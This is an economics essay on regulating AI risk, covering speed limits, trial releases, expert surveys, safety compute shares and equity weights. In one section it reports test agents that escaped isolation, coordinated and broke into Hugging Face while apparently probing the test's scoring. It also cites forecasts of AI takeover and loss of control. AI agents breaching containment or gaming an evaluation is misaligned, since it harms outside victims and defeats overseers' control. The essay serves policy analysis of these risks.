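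*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) extends this to a technology that society learns about both by using it and by waiting. A company chooses how far to scale up AI in each period and can't scale back down. The company may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing than society to take risks because it gains more from success or suffers less from failure.

The regulator first works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. It then sets that path as the company's limit and revises the limit as evidence arrives. The company pays nothing if it stays below the limit.

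This works because the company is predictably too willing to release. Suppose society and the company each gain 10 from a safe system, but from a harmful one society loses 30 and the company only 5. The company then expects a loss only if it puts the chance of harm above 67%, while society expects a loss at anything above 25%. So society also benefits when the company holds back because its private information suggests a high risk, and the limit stops the company when it wants to go faster.

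Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy guarantees society more in the worst case than the speed limit does, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk. They also prove that, among the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never want to abandon partway through. But society can lose a lot in better cases by choosing a policy for this guarantee. For example, if the company has good private evidence that its system is safe, society still has to wait for the regulator to reach the same conclusion.

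Going slowly also gives safety researchers more time, but the value of that time depends on how much their work reduces harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results hold if a dangerous technology can become safe over time.

They don't say where the limit should be now. In June 2026, they wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. They warned about this kind of inference from an absence of observed harm in their earlier paper.

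### Trial releases

A developer can often learn about the harm a system causes from a small release. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), the developer can give the system to a limited group of users, observe the harm, and then release the system to everyone or withdraw it.

If the chance of harm in the $10 billion example were 30%, general use would lose $2 billion a year on average. If harms can be discovered only through general use, releasing the system to learn about them would be worth $5 billion over the two years. A perfect laboratory test would be worth $7 billion, and a trial with 1% of users that revealed whether the system is harmful would be worth $6.98 billion. So Gans's disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman matters much less if a small group of users can reveal the harm.

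Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a trial with n users gives useful information with probability (n/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users needed for certainty and α is between 0 and 1. If α is close to zero, a handful of users is almost enough. The best trial size is

n = κ · min{(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)), 1}

Here N is the whole population, and Λ is the expected later gain from the information divided by the expected loss per user during the trial. In the example, Λ is 7/2, or 3.5. If certainty requires a trial on the whole population and α is 0.2, the best trial covers 64% of users. Getting the information in this case involves a high expected loss because the trial has to be large.

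A Pigouvian tax, economists' usual remedy for harm to others, would charge the developer for the damage. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the tax fails when the developer is more optimistic than society and the regulator can't observe the developer's beliefs.

Suppose the developer thinks the chance of harm is 10% instead of 30%, and collects the whole $10 billion benefit as revenue. If a tax makes it pay for damage after the damage happens, it expects to pay $4 billion a year and make a profit of $6 billion, so it skips the trial and releases the system to everyone. Limited liability, which caps what a company can be made to pay, weakens this kind of tax further.

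The regulator could instead charge for expected damage in advance, using its own 30% estimate. The tax is then $12 billion for a full first-year release, which makes the developer run a trial. But the developer still puts the probability of good news at 90%, while the regulator puts it at 70%, so the developer overvalues the information and runs the trial on 88% of users instead of 64%. To correct this, the regulator would have to tax optimistic developers more heavily, and every developer would then claim to be pessimistic.

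Guerreiro and colleagues propose a rule with two stages:

1. If the regulator expects the benefits of full release to exceed the harm, it allows the release. Otherwise, it limits the system to a trial of the best size.
2. After the trial, the regulator uses the results to approve the system for everyone or order its withdrawal.

The regulator can set a cap on users without knowing what the developer believes, because an optimistic developer will use the whole allowance anyway. In the model, this cap achieves the best outcome for society. A tax that jumped sharply above the permitted number of users could do the same, so the cap's advantage is only over ordinary taxes that rise in proportion to use.

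However, "best" here means best according to the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's 10% is the better estimate, the rule needlessly delays a valuable product. The regulator also has to know how many users a trial needs, which may be hard to judge for a harm nobody has seen before.

The rule also changes when a release can't be undone. Guerreiro and colleagues treat this as a case where the second period doesn't count, so the regulator either allows the system immediately or forbids it. This treatment leaves out the option of releasing the system irreversibly to some users and deciding about everyone else later. In Gans's model, that option is worthwhile even at a 26% chance of harm.

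Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented their paper, many people found it implausible that a company would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. They now point to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, under which the company restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. They describe this as a way to learn about the risks before wider deployment.

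Glasswing is good evidence that developers will sometimes hold trials voluntarily. It doesn't show that they will hold them often enough or choose the right size, and in the model an unregulated developer does neither. A restricted release can also reduce harm by keeping an AI model away from people who would misuse it, so we can infer little from the restriction alone about how much Anthropic expected to learn.

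Regulators have more experience with trials in other industries than in AI. Britain's financial regulator introduced "sandboxes", in which companies test products on limited numbers of customers, in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted them. According to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026), only one of the EU's 27 member states had a working AI sandbox in May 2026, when negotiators provisionally agreed to move the deadline for having one from August 2026 to August 2027.

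### When the test does the harm

In all of these models, an unreleased system does no harm. In Gans's model, the only downside of laboratory learning for the planner is the time it takes, and in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the harm from a trial is proportional to the number of users. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability.

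METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the breach and published its findings in August 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In the models, whoever runs an experiment sees the result before deciding what to do next. OpenAI was the experimenter here, but the victim reported the harm before OpenAI found that its agents had probably caused it.

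The $10 billion example can include this danger. With a 30% chance that the system is harmful, a perfect laboratory test is worth $7 billion. Suppose a harmful system has a probability h of escaping during the test and doing $80 billion of damage, the same as two years of general use. The test is then worth

7 − 0.3 × 80h = 7 − 24h

in billions of dollars. It is better than abandoning the system as long as h is below 29%. Cutting h from 10% to 1% is worth about $2.2 billion, so the planner should be willing to pay up to that amount for better containment before the test begins.

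If an escape could do $1 trillion of damage, the test would be worthwhile only if h were below about 2.3%. If h were 10%, the planner should abandon the test, even though its results would be just as informative. Better containment that lowered h to 1% would make the test worth $4 billion. The argument for learning before release therefore also supports some safety spending before testing.

The breach also affects the choice of regulation. Guerreiro and colleagues' rule limits the number of licences a developer can sell, but it doesn't restrict tests inside the company. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit can apply to development as well as deployment, so a regulator could use it to limit how many agents a developer tests at once, or what those agents can access, until smaller tests have shown that the containment works.

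## Unknown probabilities and unknown effectiveness of safety work

In most of the examples so far, the planner knows the probability of harm and how much each dollar of safety spending lowers it. For AI, nobody has measured either, so the planner has to rely mostly on judgment.

### What experts believe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, in three rounds from September to November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

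Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies add no new protections, and then assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

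| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new protections | With pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe releases | 16.6% | 7% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |

Without new protections, the average chance was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigation, it was still at least 5% for all of them.

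A planner can't add these percentages because the categories overlap and the catastrophes are probably correlated. An AI model that helps someone build a biological weapon could count in both of the first two rows.

The top level of harm is also too broad to give an average loss. At $10 million per life, a million deaths count as a $10 trillion loss, a hundred times the financial threshold of $100 billion, and extinction falls in the same category. A 21.5% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $21.5 billion, but if the loss is $10 trillion, the expected loss is $2.15 trillion. The survey is therefore much better evidence that experts are worried than of how much society should spend.

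Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than good general forecasters do. Their panel disagreed most about the worst outcomes. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how precisely the study measured the panel's average opinion, so the true probability could easily lie outside it.

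The fall from 21.5% to 12% would be worth $9.5 billion even at the minimum loss of $100 billion. But it may not be a reliable estimate of how well safety work performs, because the survey didn't say what the mitigation would consist of or cost, and different experts may have imagined very different programmes. Saeri and colleagues left out a spending figure, such as a percentage of GDP, because they thought even experts wouldn't know what it would mean in practice.

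Other estimates vary even more. The highest in the next table comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. The forecasting group Samotsvety and participants in forecasting tournaments give lower numbers.

| Who made the estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Humans lose control of AI | An 18-month period of very fast AI progress, with no slowdown | 75% |
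| Samotsvety | Misaligned AI takes over | By 2100 | 25% |
| Surveys of AI researchers | Extinction or a similarly bad outcome | Not limited to the next decade | Medians of 5–10% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | AI causes human extinction | This century | About 3% |
| Forecasting tournaments | A catastrophe on a stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths | By 2030 | 0.01–0.35% |

Some of this spread comes from differences in definition. The 75% applies only if developers reach fully automated coding and then continue at full speed, while the 3% includes the chance that they never get that far. Still, serious people give estimates on both sides of 2.4%, the ten-year extinction risk at which spending becomes worthwhile in Jones's model when its units are consistent.

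### Why small losses say little about large ones

Insurers estimate losses from two numbers, how often an event happens and how much it costs when it does. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from a standard insurance model in which total losses up to time t are

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of events so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. If an average of λ events occur each year, with an average loss of ξ each, the expected annual loss is λξ.

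An insurer can estimate λ and ξ for car accidents from its records, but records of AI incidents contain almost no information about catastrophes. Suppose 1,000 recorded incidents cost $1 million each on average. AI incidents might always be about this size, or one in 10,000 might cost $1 trillion, which would raise the average loss from $1 million to about $101 million.

If the second explanation is right, there is still a 90% chance that 1,000 incidents would include no trillion-dollar loss. A planner who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should therefore lower the probability of the second only from 50% to 47.5%. Under the second explanation, the chance of seeing no such loss falls below 5% only after about 30,000 incidents. Even then, the evidence would apply to the next system only if all the incidents came from systems as dangerous as that one. We can't infer from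 a record of chatbot fraud how often an AI system with much greater abilities would escape human control.

Carpenter and colleagues use Nassim Taleb's term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of treating the worst past event as the worst possible one. To counter this, they propose inventing detailed catastrophes and asking insurance underwriters to price them. The US terrorism insurance programme already does something similar. In one exercise, it asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind speed specified.

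For AI, one team would write a scenario. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway. A separate group of underwriters would estimate the scenario's probability and cost. The team would publish the results and then write another scenario.

Their model shows how much an analyst misses by relying on history. If the analyst takes account of only a share π of the imagined losses, the estimate is wrong by

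(π − 1)λξ

Suppose ordinary incidents cost $50 million a year, and an imagined attack has a 1% chance each year of costing $100 billion. The total expected loss is $1.05 billion a year. An analyst who counts only a tenth of the imagined losses would estimate $150 million a year, which is $900 million too low.

This calculation makes the strong assumption that the underwriters are right on average, though they may never learn whether their estimates were accurate. If they exaggerate the risk of frightening stories, writing more of them will increase the error in the total. Carpenter and colleagues also worry that the exercise could make analysts overconfident about catastrophes nobody has imagined. They propose a procedure but don't fit a distribution of AI losses, so a planner who wants numbers today still has to use expert opinion.

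### Choosing between models

A planner can average over the rival explanations, as in the earlier examples, but many people dislike betting on probabilities they don't trust. Two common ways to account for this are to give extra weight to the models with the worst outcomes, or to choose the policy whose worst result across all plausible models is least bad.

One version of the first approach gives model i a weight proportional to

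qᵢe^(θCᵢ)

where qᵢ is the planner's own probability that the model is right, Cᵢ is the expected cost under that model, including safety spending, and θ measures the dislike of ambiguity. If θ is zero, the weights are ordinary probabilities. As θ grows, the planner comes closer to considering only the worst model.

A more cautious planner puts extra weight on the worse model, but this raises safety spending only if a dollar prevents more expected harm in that model than in the other.

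In this invented example, a catastrophe costs $100 billion and the planner thinks two models are equally likely. In the first case, the chance of catastrophe without safety spending is 2% in one model and 18% in the other, and each $1 billion spent cuts that chance by about 39% in both. In the second case, the chance without spending is 10% in both models, but each $1 billion cuts it by about 63% in one and has no effect in the other. The table shows the best spending in billions of dollars.

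| How the planner chooses | Models disagree about the risk | Models disagree about whether spending works |
|---|---|---|
| Averages the models | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Gives the worse model more weight (θ = 0.3) | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Considers only the worst result | 4.4 | 0 |

If the probability of harm is unknown, a more cautious planner spends more because each dollar removes more risk when the risk is higher. If the effectiveness of safety work is unknown, the most cautious planner spends nothing because the money has no effect in the worse model.

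In a third case, the models differ only in a danger that spending can't reduce. Dislike of ambiguity then has no effect on spending in this example, because a dollar does the same good in every model. It would make a risk-averse society spend less if the society had to pay in the same period as the harm, because paying hurts more after a catastrophe and the worse model makes a catastrophe more likely.

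The result is clearer for spending that reduces the severity of harm, such as monitoring. If the planner knows how much monitoring would limit the damage but not how likely the harm is, monitoring prevents more expected harm in the model where harm is more likely, so giving that model extra weight raises spending.

Guarding against the worst model doesn't require assigning probabilities, but someone still has to decide which models are plausible, and the best level of spending depends heavily on that decision. Adding a model with a 75% risk to the first case raises the best spending from $4.4 billion to $7.2 billion, however unlikely that model is. In the second case, adding a model in which safety work is useless reduces the best spending to zero.

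In Jones's model with consistent units, suppose the risk of extinction is equally likely to be 0% or 10%. A planner who uses the average risk, 5%, spends 8.3% of GDP a year, while one who considers only the worst case, 10%, spends 15.8%. If the range were 0% to 2%, both would spend nothing, because even a 2% risk is too low to make the first dollar worthwhile.

Barnett and colleagues apply these ideas to a climate planner who can invest in polluting capital, clean capital or research. Research raises the chance of a breakthrough in clean technology. The planner doesn't know which of 144 climate models is right, how steep damages will become or when a breakthrough will arrive, and worries that all the models may be wrong. Warming per ton of carbon is nearly three times as high in the most sensitive climate model as in the least sensitive.

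They find that aversion to this uncertainty substantially changes how much the planner invests in each kind of capital. The important feature for AI is that doubts about the damages and doubts about the research affect the same decision. The two cases in the table show that these doubts can have opposite effects, so we can't tell whether to spend more on research just from knowing that the planner dislikes uncertainty.

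### When nobody knows how well the spending works

Even a planner who doesn't mind ambiguity should care about uncertain effectiveness. In Jones's risk function, spending x leaves a share e^(−αNx) of the removable risk, where α is the effectiveness of spending. This share is convex in α, so by Jensen's inequality, uncertainty about α raises the average share that remains. A given budget therefore removes less risk on average than it would if α were known to equal its mean.

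The best budget depends on what the *next* dollar achieves. That is proportional to the average of

αe^(−αNx)

For the first dollar, x is zero and only the average of α matters. For small budgets after that, this expression is concave in α, so uncertainty about α lowers the return. The expression becomes convex once αNx is above 2, where the budget would already remove about 86% of the removable risk at average effectiveness. Beyond that point, a modest amount of uncertainty can raise the return.

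The next table uses consistent units and Jones's other baseline assumptions. Every row has the same average α. In the last column, extinction destroys a hundred times as much value as in Jones's baseline, a case from the discussion of extreme losses.

| Effectiveness of spending | Best spending, 5% risk | Best spending, 1% risk and 100 times the value at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 8.3% of GDP | 39.5% of GDP |
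| Equally likely to be half or one and a half times the average | 7.2% | 41.5% |
| Equally likely to be zero or twice the average | 4.7% | 23.2% |

At a 5% risk, uncertainty about how effective safety work is lowers optimal spending. If the work is very effective, it reduces risk so quickly that society soon needs to spend less, and if it is less effective, the money achieves little. When far more is at stake, society already spends so much that little risk would remain if the work is very effective. Extra spending then helps mainly if the work is less effective, so moderate uncertainty raises optimal spending. But if the bad possibility is that safety work does nothing, extra spending can't help in that case either, and optimal spending falls by two-fifths.

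The effect of uncertainty also depends on which average stays fixed. Jones varies ξ, the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, between 0 and 99%. Effectiveness, α, rises faster and faster as ξ approaches 100%, so spreading ξ over this range makes the average α about 40% higher than it would be at the middle of the range, which raises the return to the first dollar. Someone who replaces a best guess of ξ with a wide range therefore also assumes, perhaps unintentionally, that safety work is more effective on average.

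### A cap on danger and a limit on delay

Dollars measure safety work at an AI lab only indirectly, because the scarce resource is often computing power. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks what a regulator can guarantee without knowing how productive safety research is. The regulator wants to cap the monthly hazard of catastrophe. It also wants to limit how late any new level of capability arrives, so that a less careful rival doesn't take the lead.

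The lab again divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. The hazard is

[h(F) + k(F)·F′]e^(−S)

where F is the capability of the best model, F′ is how fast capability is rising, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The first term, h, is the danger of having a model of that capability in use for another month. The second is the danger of training a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion.

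Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project's worked example. At full speed, the lab needs 18 months to go from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. The chance of losing control during that time is 75%. The regulator will accept a delay of up to 12 months, and the hazard cap is 0.0492 a month for the three leading companies together, or about 1.6% each.

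The minimum productivity follows in a few steps:

1. Without any safety knowledge, merely operating the final model carries a hazard of 2.82 a month. At that rate, a catastrophe would take about 11 days on average.
2. This is about 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times.
3. If the lab used all of its compute for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity in the scenario. The whole reduction would take 17.2 months.
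4. The regulator has at most 30 months, the normal 18 plus the 12 months of delay. The lab can't meet both limits if research is less than 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as assumed.

Even 0.57 might not be enough, because the calculation leaves no compute for building the final model. Gan therefore constructs a policy that works. For the first year, the lab uses all its compute for safety research. It then follows its original development path a year late. Because its compute has quadrupled, capability research takes only 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, and the lab uses the rest for safety research.

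This policy meets both limits if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed level. At 0.69 times, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the original scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years, and they receive nothing for the first 30 months. It is still unknown whether any policy meets both limits when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the assumed level.

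Better evidence on the productivity of safety research would make the safety policy much cheaper. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least as high as assumed, the lab could do only safety research for 7.5 months instead of 12 and keep serving customers afterwards. The cost over five years would fall from 13% to 4.1%, again with a remaining risk of about 8%. But if the regulator can't rule out that safety research is almost useless, it can't safely promise any cap below the final model's unprotected hazard. The same problem led the most cautious planner to spend nothing.

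All of these numbers depend on judgments. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, another figure from the AI Futures Project. This implies that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, but nobody has observed anything like that. The figures of 0.57 and 0.69 are fractions of this guess, so they would be of little help if it were ten times too high.

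Starting from a lower risk leaves the fractions in Gan's calculations unchanged only because the cap falls in the same proportion. If the full-speed risk were 25% and the cap didn't change, the minimum of 0.57 would fall to about 0.35.

The learn-first policy also relies on early safety research still being useful for much stronger models. If half of the knowledge is obsolete by then, the policy requires research to be more productive than the scenario assumes. This seems to me one of the scenario's weakest points, since a method for supervising today's models could easily fail on a model that can outwit its supervisors.

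The best time to pause depends on the same assumption. In a simpler version of the policy, without the hazard cap, a year's pause at the start cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, and starting later does no better. If half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete and stronger models make safety research three times as productive, the best time to start the pause is after about nine months. Waiting until then reduces the risk only slightly more than pausing at the start, to 27% instead of 30%.

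A slowdown can increase the danger if safety research doesn't work, because the lab spends longer operating each dangerous model. Gan tests a version of one proposal to require minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research. If safety research is useless, this requirement raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, while a year's pause at the beginning lowers it by 4.7 points. The pause helps only because the lab accumulates compute while its model is still fairly safe and then passes through the dangerous levels faster. That advantage could disappear if rapid progress is itself especially dangerous.

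A regulator has to choose whether uncertainty about effectiveness will affect the risk or the delay. Fixed shares of compute make the release dates predictable but leave the risk unknown. A hazard cap limits the monthly danger, but the delay then depends on how productive safety work turns out to be. In Gan's scenario, the cap delays development by 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. The cap also doesn't guarantee much by itself, since a lab that stayed exactly at it for 30 months would have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe.

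### Committing to a share of compute

A regulator who decides that no promise about danger is credible could require that a certain share of compute go to safety. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks how much is lost by fixing that share before knowing how safety research works.

The regulator caps customers' losses at 11.5% of the value of their services during the 18-month period. If customers supply all the extra compute, safety research's share of compute can rise from 5% to 14.8%. In the 75% scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe to 57.7%. Imposing more of the same total loss early lowers it to about 51%, because early knowledge protects every later model and customers lose less when the models serving them are weaker. The best such plan starts with more than a third of compute in safety research.

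Gan uses minimax regret to choose a share without knowing the technology. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result the planner could have achieved with full information. The planner picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

Minimizing regret gives a more sensible answer than the worst-case rule in the earlier $100 billion example, where the spending either works or does nothing. Under this rule, the planner spends $1.1 billion. If safety work is useless, that money is wasted. If it works, the planner has spent too little, and total costs are $1.1 billion higher than they could have been. Spending nothing would avoid the first regret but lead to a regret of $6.7 billion if safety work is effective.

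Gan tests 13 possible technologies for safety research. They differ in how productive the research is, whether its results remain useful for stronger models, and whether it also speeds up capability research. In the ten technologies where it does not speed up capability research, the chosen share leaves the risk at most 0.28 percentage points higher than the best share for that technology would, so the regulator loses almost nothing by committing early.

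This result is surprisingly good news, but it applies only to constant shares and to technologies that all face the same limit on lost services. If the regulator had to choose the limit as well, the productivity of safety research would matter much more, as it does in Jones's model. Even the best constant share leaves a 57.7% risk in the main scenario, so a regret of 0.28 points doesn't mean that the lab is safe.

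Regret is much larger when safety research also speeds up capabilities. It reaches 5.9 points if customers can use all the compute that capability research frees at the end. Customers then lose less from safety research because better models arrive sooner, so an informed regulator would require more of it. In these tests, learning whether safety work has this side effect is worth more than learning whether its productivity is low.

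The extra compute can come from capability research instead of customers. This delays better models but also gives safety researchers more time. Which option loses less value depends partly on how much compute customers could use once capability research ends. In Gan's main scenario, taking compute from customers loses less if they could use more than 63.5% of the total.

If capability research starts with more than about 64% of a lab's compute, slowing it is a cheaper way to fund more safety work than serving fewer customers, regardless of what customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use as well as research, so the research share may still be below 64%. It is therefore hard to tell which option would be cheaper for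 a lab like Anthropic.

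## Who bears the harm and who pays

When a lab shifts computing power from customers to safety research, the customers get less service, and much of the protection goes to other people. A model that treats society as one person with one income can't represent this split. The same total loss can lower wellbeing by very different amounts, depending on who suffers it.

### The same loss, shared differently

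Suppose everyone has the same income and an AI accident destroys 1% of total income. The table shows the average fall in wellbeing when everyone shares the loss and when only a few people bear it.

| Who loses | Logarithmic utility | Jones's utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone loses 1% | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| 2% of people lose 50% | 0.0139 | 0.0200 |
| 1.1% of people lose 90% | 0.0256 | 0.1000 |

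The calculation is the same as for an uncertain loss. If every person had a 2% chance of losing half their income, expected wellbeing would also fall by 0.0139. The E in the planner's condition, an average over possible losses, can also be an average over people. In the earlier example, the planner raised spending from 2.4% to 3.5% of consumption when a sure loss of half became an even chance of losing 10% or 90%. The planner would raise spending by the same amount if half the population were certain to lose 10% and the other half 90%.

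Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues (2015), in *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices*, compare their objection to averaging over people with Weitzman's objection, in his argument about extreme losses, to averaging over possible futures.

Unequal losses differ from uncertain ones when compensation is possible, because people who escape an accident can help its victims, while nobody in a lucky future can send money to people in an unlucky one. If the other 98% share the cost of the victims' 50% losses, everyone ends up 1% poorer and the fall in wellbeing drops from 0.0139 to 0.0101. Making up only half of each victim's loss still removes about four-fifths of the extra harm caused by concentrating the losses on a few people.

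A concentrated loss is therefore a reason to spend more on safety only if society won't compensate the victims. That is a reasonable worry for most harms, and people who die can't be compensated at all.

### Equity weights and the carbon price

People also start with different incomes. An equity weight counts a dollar lost by a poorer person as more than a dollar lost by a richer one. If person i consumes cᵢ and a reference person consumes c_r, the weight is

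(c_r/cᵢ)^γ

where γ measures aversion to inequality. In 2014, output per person was about $51,000 in the United States and $3,600 in Africa. With an American as the reference, a dollar lost in Africa counts as $6.40 if γ is 0.7, $14 if it is 1, and about $200 if it is 2.

Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol (2007), in *Equity Weighting and the Marginal Damage Costs of Climate Change*, found that equity weights substantially raise estimates of the damage from carbon dioxide, and can turn an estimated benefit into a cost. The estimates differed by a factor of about a hundred depending on which region they used as the reference. A dollar is worth more to a poor person, so the same harm converts into fewer dollars when the reference region is poor. A planner who converts the costs of prevention in the same way will approve the same policies whichever region is the reference.

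The planner should not compare a weighted benefit with an unweighted cost borne elsewhere. If an American company pays for a safeguard, the planner should use American dollars to express the harm it prevents.

In an ordinary utility function, one number sets both the planner's aversion to inequality and how heavily the planner discounts a richer future. Raising it gives more weight to today's poor but less to later generations, so the net effect on the carbon price is unclear. *Inequality and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Anthoff and Emmerling, 2016) uses two numbers instead, 0.7 for aversion to inequality between regions and 1.5 for aversion to inequality over time, and applies them in two climate models, RICE (the regional version of DICE) and FUND.

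| Social cost of carbon, dollars per ton of carbon dioxide | RICE | FUND |
|---|---|---|
| No equity weights | 15.7 | 3.0 |
| Weights for inequality between regions | 41.2 | 7.6 |
| Weights for inequality between countries, damages proportional to income | 39.5 | 7.0 |

The two models' damage estimates differ by a factor of five, but the weights multiply both by about two and a half. These figures use the United States as the reference region. If the reference region is poor, the weights lower the estimates instead.

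Part of the evidence for 0.7 is how much rich countries give in foreign aid. That seems a weak basis for a planner's values, because a government can give little aid while its citizens believe it should give more. Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol make a similar point about tax codes: a tax code might reflect a society's aversion to inequality, but it might also be unfair.

### When the poor lose most

Average damages in a region can also hide who suffers within it. Dennig and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of equal size, one earning $4,000 per person a year and the other $40,000. Damage of 5% costs one person from each group a combined $2,200. The last column shows the average fall in wellbeing, assuming logarithmic utility.

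| How the groups share the loss | Poorer person loses | Richer person loses | Fall in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to income | $200 | $2,000 | 0.05 |
| Equally | $1,100 | $1,100 | 0.17 |
| In inverse proportion to income | $2,000 | $200 | 0.35 |

Dennig and colleagues divide each of RICE's 12 regions into five income groups and keep Nordhaus's discounting. When damages are proportional to income, the best carbon price is almost the same as in a model without inequality inside regions. The price is significantly higher when everyone in a region loses the same amount. When damages are inversely proportional to income, it is about as high as under the much lighter discounting of the Stern Review, a 2006 British report that gave future generations nearly full weight.

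The inverse case may be too extreme. Dennig and colleagues found few estimates of how damage varies with income. One estimate, for tropical storms, lies between the proportional and equal cases.

They also tested whether redistribution could replace the extra emissions cuts. In the equal-loss case, each region would need a 65% tax on consumption, paid back in equal amounts to everyone, to bring the carbon price down to the level it would have without inequality. This assumes the tax doesn't discourage work. No transfer from the four richest regions to the other eight, shared equally among their residents, would be enough.

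Compensating the victims directly is more effective. *The social cost of carbon and inequality* (Kornek, Klenert et al., 2021) models national governments that decide how to share losses from climate change. If rich and poor people lose the same absolute amount and governments don't compensate them, the social cost of carbon in some regions is up to four times as high as it would be without inequality. If governments redistribute in line with their own country's preferences, the increase is at most about 40%, and with logarithmic utility there is none.

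Kornek and colleagues find that if one government does not compensate its poor households for disproportionate climate damage, the social cost of carbon tends to rise in every country, because cutting emissions anywhere protects those households. An AI company in a country with generous social insurance likewise should not assume that the insurance covers everyone its model could hurt.

### When inequality is a reason to spend less

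Inequality lowers the best level of safety spending if the likely victims are rich, if the poor pay for the protection, or if delaying deployment deprives the poor of something valuable.

Suppose a safety programme costs $440 for each pair of people and removes a 30% chance of the $2,200 loss. It prevents $660 of expected damage, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test in every case. The next table uses logarithmic utility instead, assuming that society pays one period before the harm and doesn't discount. In the last column, the programme is a delay, and its whole cost is the $440 that the poorer person would have gained from an earlier release.

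| Who would bear the loss | Both pay 1% of income | Both pay $220 | Poorer person misses a $440 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the richer person | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
| Both, in proportion to income | Worthwhile | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
| Both equally | Worthwhile | Worthwhile | About even |
| Both, in inverse proportion | Worthwhile | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |

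Equal payments of $220 lower average wellbeing three times as much as payments of 1% of income, because $220 is over 5% of the poorer person's earnings. Dennig and colleagues make the same point about climate policy, where the best carbon price is lower if the poor pay more than their share of the cost of cutting emissions.

The last column matters for AI because an inexpensive medical or tutoring system could be most useful to people who can't afford a doctor or a tutor. A planner who applies equity weights to the harms of a release should also apply them to the benefits a delay would postpone. A developer can sometimes avoid the conflict between preventing those harms and providing the benefits sooner by releasing the useful part of a system and holding back the dangerous part.

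### Who is exposed to harm from AI

The best recent evidence on exposure is expert opinion. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues surveyed specialists, who rated AI users and the general public as the groups most vulnerable to AI risks, and information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. The specialists gave most of the responsibility for addressing those risks to developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies. The vulnerability ratings don't show whether the victims would be rich or poor, so a planner can't derive equity weights from them.

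Job loss is the clearest case of concentrated harm. Saeri and colleagues' panel put the chance of catastrophic results from inequality and unemployment by 2030 at more than 10%, even with pragmatic mitigation. People can be worse off on average when total income hasn't fallen. Suppose AI halves the income of 2% of people and the money goes to everyone else in equal shares. With logarithmic utility, average wellbeing falls by 0.0039, more than a third as much as if everyone had lost 1% of their income. A planner who looked only at total output would miss this harm because average damage is zero.

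Job loss is often a poor reason for safety spending before release, because a government can later see who has lost work and compensate them from the gains. If the government is unlikely to do so, slowing the release becomes more valuable, although it is a costly substitute for unemployment insurance.

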